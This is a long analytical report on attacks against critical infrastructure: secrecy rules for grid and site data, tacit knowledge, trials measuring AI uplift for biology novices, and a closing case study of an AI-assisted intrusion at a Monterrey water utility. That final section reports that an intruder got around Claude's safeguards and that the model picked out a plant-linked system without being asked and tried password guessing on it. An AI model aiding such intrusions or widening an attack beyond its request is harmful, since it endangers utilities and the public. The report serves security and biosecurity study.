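Safety equipment explains some of the failed attacks that people attribute to the attackers' ignorance. It shut down the plant in Saudi Arabia, and in Ukraine the grid's protection kept working despite the attack. Cary and Cebul point out that some protection is purely mechanical, such as a valve that opens by itself when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. A cyberattack can't reach devices that aren't connected to any network, so they limit the damage even when the attackers understand the plant perfectly.

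An attacker can in principle reach protection that runs on computers, but has to understand it as well as the machinery it protects. The sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire and the supermarket refrigerators had little protection against someone who could send them commands, so Boden and the French attackers needed to know less.

The layout of a company's network matters too. SANS, a security training organization, argues that intruders moved quickly from entry to impact where networks had few internal barriers, and that the same intrusions were slower and easier to manage where there were more. It attributes the difference to "structure" and explicitly rules out staffing and tools. SANS sells training in defending such networks, but its point would apply even to the most expert attacker, who has to reach the machinery before engineering knowledge is useful.

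Luck has also limited what attackers could do. Iranian hackers got into the systems of a small dam outside New York City in 2013, with minimal effect on its operation, according to CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. US prosecutors later said the hackers' access would normally have let them operate the dam's gate, but workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance.

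*Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that CyberAv3ngers has a new campaign against the water and energy sectors in the United States and Britain. Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. This suggests that a group can become more skilled while attacking poorly defended utilities, and that its clumsy early attacks are a poor guide to what it will be able to do later.

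## How secret infrastructure information is

Attackers who have learned how controllers work still need knowledge of the specific site, and drawings, permit applications or maintenance records usually contain much of it. In the United States, four sets of rules keep some of this information from the public, but all of them leave gaps.

### What the rules cover

Officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it and its release could be expected to damage national security. A person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to read classified information. Companies and towns own most American infrastructure, so their drawings are normally not classified, although a government analysis of the same equipment might be.

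The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate power grid, has a category for sensitive but unclassified material. FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003) created the category in response to the September 11 attacks and set up a procedure for requesting information that people could not get under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for government records. Congress strengthened the protection in 2015, and FERC revised its procedures the next year. The material is now called Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII).

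Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), CEII covers only information that a federal agency has produced or received and that FERC or the Secretary of Energy has designated. Owners can get CEII about their own facilities from FERC's staff, and so can their contractors if they have written authorization, according to FERC guidance reposted by The Black Vault, an archive of government documents. Other people have to file a request and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The designation lapses after five years unless officials renew it, though a substation may last for decades. FERC also reserves the right to restrict information that companies filed earlier, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), but it can't recall copies people have already made.

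Protected Critical Infrastructure Information is material that owners voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. Congress created this category in 2002 so that companies could report their weaknesses without the press publishing them or regulators using them in a complaint. Federal, state and local officials may see the material if they have the required training and need it. The protection covers only what the company submitted, so anyone who lawfully learns the same fact elsewhere may publish it.

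Manufacturers protect their designs and code as trade secrets, which they show to customers and contractors under contract. The law punishes theft of these secrets, such as Sinovel's, but generally allows someone to buy a product and work out how it functions. Such secrecy may have little to do with safety, since the law professor Peter Swire argues in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006) that the effect of disclosure on a company's competitive position is largely independent of its effect on security. Cary and Cebul count the obscure, proprietary languages that industrial machines use among an attacker's difficulties. But ten companies held 67 percent of the world market for factory automation in 2019, so learning one manufacturer's secrets may help an attacker at many plants.

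### Ciphers and power stations

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Only the key, which users can change, should have to be secret. Cryptographers still follow this principle. The security specialist Bruce Schneier explains in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004) that keys are short and easy to replace, but says of other secrets that "once they're lost, they're lost forever".

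Schneier applied the principle to infrastructure after the Department of Homeland Security asked regulators to keep telephone companies' network outage reports secret. He argued that attackers already know that most networks depend on a few heavily connected hubs, so defenders should protect the hubs rather than hide them.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits power stations less well than ciphers, because a utility can quickly change a leaked password but can't move its pipes if its drawings leak. Engineers designing a new plant can still assume that attackers will see the drawings, and rely on devices such as mechanical relief valves, which work even if attackers know about them. The owner of a 40-year-old plant may not be able to do this, and would be foolish to publish its drawings on principle. Schneier himself concedes that secrecy hinders "dumb" terrorists who couldn't find a weakness on their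 own.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why computer experts tend to distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. In his model, disclosure makes sense when it would mainly help defenders, and secrecy makes sense when disclosure would mainly help attackers. When disclosure would help both a great deal, the usual answer is to share the information only with trusted people.

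Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and loses value when attackers can try repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Hackers can probe a firewall or a widely sold program as often as they like. They can also buy a common controller and study it at leisure, but a plant's particular arrangement of pipes and settings exists in one place, where each attempt risks discovery. By this reasoning, keeping a site's details secret protects more than keeping a product's design secret. A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions.

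Swire adds that disclosure does more good when there are many defenders and no way to reach only them. This is true of the thousands of small US water utilities, and it is a good reason for US agencies to publish their warnings about attacks on controllers. But such warnings also help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that disclosing software flaws fully, rather than in a limited way, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. Those results cover only attackers' behavior, while Swire's calculation also includes the benefit to defenders.

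### What RAND found in public maps

After the September 11 attacks, federal agencies removed many maps and images from public view. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey asked RAND, a research organization, whether such material helped attackers. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) surveyed 465 federal sources and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. They judged fewer than 6 percent of these potentially useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent were both useful and hard to find elsewhere, and none was essential to an attack. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reported four databases that were both useful and unique, all of which agencies had already withdrawn.

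The researchers distinguished choosing a target from planning an attack on it. Information for choosing a target was abundant, and they found similar or better material among more than 300 non-federal sources. Planning an attack required more current and detailed information, such as a site's internal layout and security practices, which owners didn't normally publish. The researchers expected attackers to get it by watching the site, reading textbooks and trade journals, or talking to people who knew that kind of facility.

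RAND's conclusion was mainly about whether withdrawing federal data would help, so it doesn't show that the data were harmless. A map that is available from three other places fails the test of uniqueness but can still be useful to an attacker. The proposed test also assesses one dataset at a time, so it could miss what several innocuous datasets reveal when combined.

Sharp satellite images and street-level photographs were rare or expensive in 2004 but are now a normal part of online maps. Owners have also connected more of their equipment and records to networks since then, so an attacker abroad may be able to steal the planning information that RAND expected people to gather near the site. The attackers who copied controllers' program files from American utilities in 2026 did this.

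### The grid study that was and wasn't secret

Early in 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then FERC's chairman, had his staff identify the country's most important electrical substations and simulate losing them. A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that an attack on just nine of them could cause blackouts across the country, according to the Associated Press's *Gov’t says report on power grid threats mishandled* (2014). The newspaper gave the substations' regions but not their names. Senator Lisa Murkowski called the article shocking in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Sen. Murkowski Calls for DOE IG to Examine Disclosure*. Cheryl LaFleur, who by then led FERC, said that publishing such information could weaken the grid's security, according to E&E News' *FERC moving to protect ‘sensitive’ information on the grid*.

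Officials disagreed about whether the study was secret. In April 2014 the Energy Department's inspector general said that FERC should have protected it as a national security matter, but in August the department ruled it unclassified. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) describes how Wellinghoff and his staff had shared the study with companies and other agencies for months without a classification review. Wellinghoff told investigators that he considered it unclassified because it drew on public sources, and that he wanted utilities to fix the weaknesses. Some of his staff had feared that the study would help terrorists.

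FERC's staff first presented the possible effects on the grid as devastating, but called the scenarios hypothetical when they asked for a ruling. The department's classifiers then concluded that the results depended on highly unlikely assumptions, including the failure of all the relevant safety systems. The newspaper may have given away less than senators feared. But officials also had a reason to play down the danger, because they believed that classifying the study would stop them from sharing it with utilities. The inspector general replied that the government could give company staff security clearances.

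If Wellinghoff was right about the sources, the sensitive part was the conclusion his staff drew from them. An outsider would have had to repeat their work, which relied on FERC's and the industry's computer models of the grid.

The inspector general also confirmed that there was apparently no penalty for former government employees, or people who had never worked for the government, who disclosed sensitive but unclassified information. In February 2014, before the Journal's article, LaFleur had told Congress that a specific exemption from the Freedom of Information Act would be very helpful. The 2015 law provided one, but it did not stop outsiders from publishing what they worked out for themselves.

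### Stolen drawings and recorded data

In February 2024 the US National Security Agency and its partners announced that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had been inside the IT networks of some American infrastructure operators for years, preparing to disrupt OT in a crisis (NSA, 2024). The accompanying advisory, CISA, NSA and FBI's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, describes one break-in where the group collected and probably stole diagrams and documentation on OT equipment. Judging by The Record's *CISA, FBI warn of China-linked hackers pre-positioning*, the victim appears to have been a water utility whose network the hackers were in for nine months.

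The agencies believe that the group mainly collects information that would help it cause physical effects later. That case is their only public evidence that the group has stolen OT documents, and they also endorse industry reports that it usually stays quiet and takes little besides passwords. It has had many opportunities to take more. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group has infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. Energy Department facilities and utilities are among those affected, according to sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

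None of the four sets of rules would have prevented this theft, because they restrict what people may release, and the hackers took the documents from the owner's server. China has plenty of power and water engineers who could interpret the documents. The drawings may be out of date, but hackers who still have access can check whether they are.

Plants also store information in a *data historian*, a database that records sensor readings and the commands that controllers and operators give. Cary and Cebul's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, makes protecting this data its first recommendation. Researchers had built a machine learning model of a laboratory water plant from the historian's records alone, and what they learned from the model also held on the plant itself. Attackers with such a model could rehearse on their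 own computers without alerting anyone. The recorded data would therefore give them some process knowledge and site knowledge that no employee had written down.

Their argument is limited because the laboratory plant lacked the mechanical protection that a real one might have, and attackers would still have to steal the data and understand the equipment. Cary and Cebul forecast that only advanced groups would benefit, partly because machine learning was hard to use in 2020. AI models can now write much of the necessary software, so that obstacle has shrunk, but the need for industrial expertise may have changed less.

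### What secrecy costs

Locking the historian's data away from everyone would hurt operators, who use it to find faults and run the plant more efficiently, and researchers, who need realistic data to build systems that detect intrusions. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about maps. Emergency services need them during a disaster, and boaters and oil companies need them to avoid accidents. Baker and colleagues recommend weighing such losses before restricting information, though they admit that officials can estimate them only roughly.

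Secrecy can also protect bad work. Schneier recalls that software companies denied that their products had flaws until outsiders began publishing those flaws. Public outage reports also pressured telephone companies to improve their service. Similarly, the FERC study's alarming result reached the White House and Congress, but independent engineers couldn't examine the assumptions that the department later called highly unlikely.

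Sharing secrets with a trusted few creates a different risk, because a collection of many companies' weaknesses is worth attacking. Bosch (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*, reports that US officials believe intruders used an AI-powered tool in recent breaches involving systems at the CIA and the FBI. A utility deciding whether to send the government a list of its weak points has to consider how well the government can protect that list.

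### When collecting facts becomes cheap

Public facts about infrastructure are tedious to collect, which has partly protected them. They are scattered among thousands of documents, many of them long, technical and badly indexed, and a person has to recognize which ones matter. AI models read quickly, and tedium doesn't slow them down. They make the most difference to attackers who lacked patience or expertise, since a foreign intelligence service could always pay analysts to do the reading. Schneier thought secrecy could still keep information from these less capable attackers.

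AI also weakens the case for judging documents one at a time. A regulator may correctly judge each of ten filings harmless and still reveal sensitive information by releasing them all, if AI can now combine them for a few dollars. Withdrawing the filings later may achieve little because copies survive.

Something similar may be happening with software. PentesterLab (2026), which sells security training, thinks AI has made it far easier to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks. That is one company's impression, and it concerns program code, which attackers can test on their own computers. Conclusions about a plant are harder to check. A model can fill gaps in the public record with details typical of similar plants, but the site may differ, and an attacker without access may not find out until the attack fails.

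AI can't collect what nobody has recorded or released, and most of the planning information that RAND called scarce was of this kind. It stays scarce only while owners keep it off exposed networks and staff don't paste it into public AI models. Owners can also use AI to check what their own public documents reveal in combination, and they know better than outsiders do which conclusions are correct. A regulator could do the same for a whole industry by repeating RAND's survey and judging the datasets together. It would then have to decide who may read the result, as FERC did in 2013.

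## Whether AI can supply hands-on skill: the dispute and the laboratory trials

AI models learn mostly from recorded material, and much of what a skilled person knows has never been recorded. Researchers disagree about whether AI can supply hands-on skill despite this gap. Most of the evidence comes from biology, because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help amateurs make dangerous microbes.

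Collins doubts that machines can acquire collective tacit knowledge, because nobody knows how to make them part of society. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he argued that computers would not match people's fluency in language until they were embedded in society as people are. Language models have since become fluent by training on vast amounts of human writing, so text seems to contain more of this knowledge than he expected. His argument is stronger for customs that nobody writes down, such as which alarms a particular night shift ignores.

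The economist David Autor met a similar problem when he asked which jobs computers take over. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he argued that tasks people can do but can't describe have resisted automation because a programmer has to spell out every step. He called this Polanyi's paradox and described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a task needs little judgment, as car factories do for their robots. They can also use machine learning, in which a computer works out the rules from many examples, so nobody has to state them.

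Machine learning gets around the paradox only if there are examples to learn from. There are billions of photographs and pages of text, but few recordings of how hard a technician presses or of failed attempts. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that a written procedure may include an instruction to handle a liquid gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment. Experienced biologists told her they had learned this by failing repeatedly while someone more experienced watched.

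### Whether skill is the obstacle at all

In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments of AI models wrongly assume that tacit knowledge keeps amateurs from making biological weapons. They also argue that the usual tests miss how much AI can help both beginners and people who already have some skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* says that Brent and McKelvey define knowledge as no longer tacit once someone can express it in words. They break what people call tacit knowledge into separate abilities and ask whether an AI model could explain each one.

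Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who built a bomb in 2011 using information from the internet. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work used with animal viruses. But his notes describe unexpected problems and repeated troubleshooting, so he seems to have developed judgment through practice. He didn't need a teacher, and neither did the Australians who measured sapphire. His case is also a single success in chemistry, which Danzig thought was easier to learn from written instructions than growing bacteria.

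Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 and found that they gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. This is good evidence of what the models could explain, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could have followed the explanation.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied to arguments of this kind in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. She objects that they treat tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that someone could write down, which leaves out communal knowledge and organizational culture. She adds that analysts tend to look only at the first stage of making a weapon, and that people have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would make expertise unnecessary.

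Both sides risk winning the dispute through how they define tacit knowledge. If whatever a model can explain counts as explicit knowledge, no model could ever supply tacit knowledge, however useful its explanations. Experiments on individuals also could not show that tacit knowledge is unimportant if it includes the culture of a whole organization. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own, more practical proposal is for researchers to watch scientists use AI in their experiments and see where they get stuck.

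In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined experience at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that carrying out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that critics of AI risk treat all these skills as one barrier, although the simplest ways to do harm need only the basic ones.

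They point out that 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter an international biological engineering competition each year. That shows the basics are teachable, but most of those students presumably have a teacher and a working laboratory. A commenter on Olvera's essay who has laboratory experience similarly argued that basic coordination is enough for most of the materials she describes. Olvera's biologists and Jia's colleagues may each be right about different parts of the work.

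### A written test of practical knowledge

The best-known attempt to test AI on unwritten laboratory knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues from SecureBio and other organizations. Virologists wrote and reviewed questions about practical laboratory problems that researchers usually learn to solve from colleagues. The test taker has to pick every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. The full version has 279 questions, 172 of which require looking at an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one developer's report on tests of its own model.

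Expert virologists answered about 22 percent of the questions correctly, even though each got questions from their own specialty and could search the internet. OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44 percent. It outscored 94 percent of the experts in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

A written test can't measure knowledge that nobody can put into words, because the question writers had to put the answers into words. It can measure knowledge that experts could state but seldom do, which Collins calls relational. Such knowledge still matters, since it was most of what the people trying to copy the laser lacked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the result as practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project from start to finish.

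Another reason for caution is that the experts, who handle viruses for a living, got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. People can evidently succeed in the laboratory without doing well on the test, so a high score may not be enough to succeed there.

After years of talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, Collins, a sociologist, answered technical questions about their field alongside a physicist. Most of the specialists who judged the answers couldn't tell which of the two was the sociologist. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans call this *interactional expertise*, meaning fluency in the language of a craft without the ability to practice it. An AI model that excels at written questions may have something similar. But an adviser with interactional expertise can still be very useful to someone who has the equipment and does the physical work.

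Researchers have also tested whether people with no background in biology do better on such questions with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program did computer-based tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, reports that the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several of the tests. However, they generally did worse than the AI models did alone, so they did not get the full benefit of the models.

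The groups were small, and some participants had experience evaluating AI models or writing prompts for them. Still, an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance. AI greatly reduces how much a person needs to know for tasks done entirely on a computer.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The trial assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier trials of this kind were short or had ten participants or fewer.

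The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, and they could not ask other people for help. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off.

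The researchers registered the trial's design and main measure of success in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. These precautions are reassuring because one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies, which would have preferred a finding that their products gave little help.

In the AI group, 4 people (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. This difference could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

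Success was so rare that the trial could not measure its main outcome well. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that at the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results on the individual tasks were more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 69 percent of participants grew the cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

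Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86 percent. They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it fits the pattern across the steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

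The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. It provided a laboratory, materials and safety training, which a person working in secret would have to find. It also let participants practice the steps separately, without having to combine them into one project. But they could not study at home or ask an expert, and they had only 156 hours, about four ordinary working weeks. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, that is barely enough to learn to run a procedure reliably. The trial shows that most novices can't do this work quickly, with or without mid-2025 AI. It did not test what a determined person could do in a year.

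#### What forecasters expected

Many experts expected more people to succeed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results beforehand. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but usually no special knowledge of the subject, were closer, with 8 and 16 percent.

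The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, as the weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed apparently had. The comparison is rough because there were so few virologists, but it is a reason to be wary of experts' impressions of how much skill their own field requires, whether they are control engineers or virologists.

### Why test scores and laboratory results came apart

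Part of the explanation is that the written tests and the trial measured different things. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model answers questions that experts have phrased precisely and that include the relevant facts. In the trial, novices had to notice that something had gone wrong, decide what to tell the model, and judge whether its answer made sense. Hong and colleagues think novices often lacked the background for this. A beginner may spend a week following a bad suggestion that an expert could ignore.

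Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more heavily or uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells, though more skilled use might have helped.

Over the course of the trial, people in the AI group came to find the models less useful, while people without them increasingly believed that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because some knowledge is easier to show than to describe. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which a chatbot's text cannot easily do. Similarly, in Collins's account of the laser, people trying to copy it learned from a visit what was missing from the circuit diagram. But video also lets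 someone pass on part of a skill without being in the room.

Errors also compound over the steps of a procedure. An AI model that gets nine out of ten decisions right would score 90 percent on a test of separate questions. In a procedure that requires ten such decisions in a row, it would get all of them right only about 35 percent of the time, if its errors were independent and nobody caught them. A person who can see a mistake and try again will do better, though a beginner may not if they can't tell which decision was wrong.

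#### Bad advice

A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that people overestimated the role of hand skill in the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, studied the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, whose first step, choosing materials, required only a computer.

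Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had made choices that could have worked in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21 percent, and a lack of hand skill seemed to have stopped the other 44. But many participants had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

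By these figures, 48 people in the AI group requested materials but did not succeed. Of these, 31 had made a wrong choice before the handwork began, and some of them would probably have failed at the handwork too. The other 17 failed despite making workable choices, so practical difficulties stopped many people. People who chose correctly may have been more careful than the rest, which would make 41 percent too high an estimate for everyone.

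Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial weaker evidence that tacit knowledge protects. Much of the failure came from incorrect explicit knowledge, which AI developers know how to improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. They expect a new trial to show more uplift.

### Newer models

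Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, still relies on the 2025 trial for evidence on novices' laboratory work and calls the evidence mixed. Such trials are slow. METR's account, written by one of the trial's authors, says the study took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was running.

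After learning the results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7 percent of novices to succeed with AI in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, because they were made before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice, and models have improved quickly since then. A mid-2025 finding of zero uplift is weak evidence about what people could do with AI at the end of 2026.

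*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) instead tested newer models on decisions that scientists make between experiments. For each of 20 decisions from real laboratory records, it gave AI agents the evidence the scientists had at the time and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

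A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge, but they seemed to lack a sense of which facts mattered. That sense resembles the judgment that Jia and colleagues say takes people years to acquire. The result is limited because each agent tried each task only once. The scoring also followed the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent with a different but sensible plan would have lost marks. The benchmark also belongs to a company, Gamow Labs, that is looking for partners.

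For similar reasons, OpenAI has developed a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, which it introduced in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026. OpenAI explains that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting results of ordinary work. Models that learn from scientific papers may get the same incomplete view of laboratory work.

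#### Robots and automated laboratories

AI could also reduce the need for human skill by directing machines that do the manual work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes Coscientist, which combined the older model GPT-4 with laboratory automation and carried out chemistry experiments with some human help. The same review cites a 2025 study in which models' ability to answer questions did not reliably translate into laboratory competence, much as in the trial with novices.

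General-purpose robots are still at an early stage in laboratories. AI already reads papers and plans experiments, but "execution still falls to a human operator", according to *LabVLA* (2026), a study of robots for laboratory work. Drug companies run highly automated laboratories, but Olvera notes that experts must recalibrate them for each new kind of work. The engineers of these laboratories remove the need for judgment by controlling the surroundings, which is Autor's other way around the paradox. The next user may then not need the skill, as with the TEA laser once a manufacturer sold it. Even the most skeptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that robots would eventually make laboratory skill easier to transfer.

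### A project with a part that AI can't speed up

A remaining need for hands-on learning can limit how much AI speeds up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of which go to learning by practice. If AI makes the other 60 days of work ten times faster, they take 6 days and the whole project takes 46, which is only about 2.2 times faster than before.

Speeding up the 60 days of other work even more would add little. A hundredfold speedup would still leave a project of 40.6 days, and no speedup could bring it below 40. If AI also halved the hands-on work, the original tenfold speedup would cut the project to 26 days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a project has *H* days of hands-on work and *R* days of other work, and AI makes the other work *s* times faster, the project takes *H* + *R*/*s* days.

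The calculation assumes, often wrongly, that the list of steps stays the same. AI might find a method that avoids a difficult step, or someone might buy a finished part instead of learning to make it. Either could bring the total below 40 days. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard laboratory procedure that made it 79 times as efficient. This shows that AI can change what people do at the bench as well as how fast they prepare for it, but it doesn't show that the procedure became faster or that beginners could carry it out.

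Advice also affects how long the hands-on part of the project takes, because much of the time at the bench goes to attempts that fail for reasons a good adviser could have foreseen. Bad advice would lengthen the work, but better advice would shorten it even if AI taught no manual skill, which may be why people in the AI group grew their cells sooner and with fewer attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the project gets finished. In the trial, about 94 percent of participants did not complete the core tasks in the time they had, so an average completion time would be a poor measure of how they did. For people who might give up, whether AI keeps them going past the early failures matters more than how many days it saves. The AI group's progress through the early steps suggests that AI could do this.

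The hands-on part may be much smaller for a cyberattack on a plant. Someone who has reached a controller over the internet doesn't need manual skill, and an AI agent could send the commands itself, so no novice could misread its advice. The attacker would still have to learn how the equipment responds, which Stuxnet's developers reportedly did by testing on real machines. If that requires a physical copy of the plant, then by Amdahl's law preparation can't take less time than the testing, however much AI speeds up the other steps. The testing could take much less time if an accurate simulation is good enough, because an AI agent could practice in it thousands of times.

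## Intrusions in which attackers used AI

In January 2026 an intruder who showed no knowledge of industrial machinery used commercial AI models to break into a Mexican water utility. The AI picked out a system connected to the plant, although nobody had asked it to look for one, but the attempt to get into that system failed. This is the best-documented case of an intruder using AI to try to reach operational technology (OT), because investigators recovered many of the intruder's files and conversations with the AI.

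### The Monterrey water utility

The intrusion was part of a larger campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into 11 Mexican government organizations and the utility that handles water and drainage for the Monterrey area, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the campaign after finding the intruder's long conversations with Anthropic's Claude publicly accessible online. Claims Journal (2026) carried a Bloomberg story in which Gambit said the intruder had stolen 150 gigabytes of government data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit's researchers didn't think a foreign government was responsible.

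Among the supposed victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems, and the water utility did not comment. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the hacker had eventually gotten around Claude's safeguards. OpenAI also banned accounts and said its models had refused the hacker's requests, while Gambit said ChatGPT had given useful advice. Both could be partly right, because ChatGPT may have refused some requests and answered others, as Claude did.

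Gambit asked Dragos, an American industrial security company, to examine the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos studied more than 350 files left over from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. It published its findings in May 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) cites press coverage from May 7.

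Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the intruder got into the utility's office IT and then had Claude survey the internal network. Claude found a system that links the office network to the plant's equipment, identified its purpose and rated it a valuable target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and made two rounds of automated password guesses, all of which failed. The intruder went back to stealing data, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached any control system or could see how the plant was running.

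### What the AI contributed

Claude supplied explicit knowledge of what this kind of industrial software does, which anyone can look up. It also gained a little site knowledge when it found that this utility had such a system. Dragos estimates that Claude, using techniques that were already public, took hours to write attack software that would normally have taken days or weeks.

Claude did not get the intruder into the plant. An ordinary password stopped the attempt before it required any understanding of water treatment, so the failure is not evidence that a lack of know-how protects waterworks. If one of the password guesses had been right, Claude might have had to interpret readings from pumps and tanks it knew nothing about. It might have done so correctly, or confidently given a wrong interpretation to someone who couldn't tell it was wrong.

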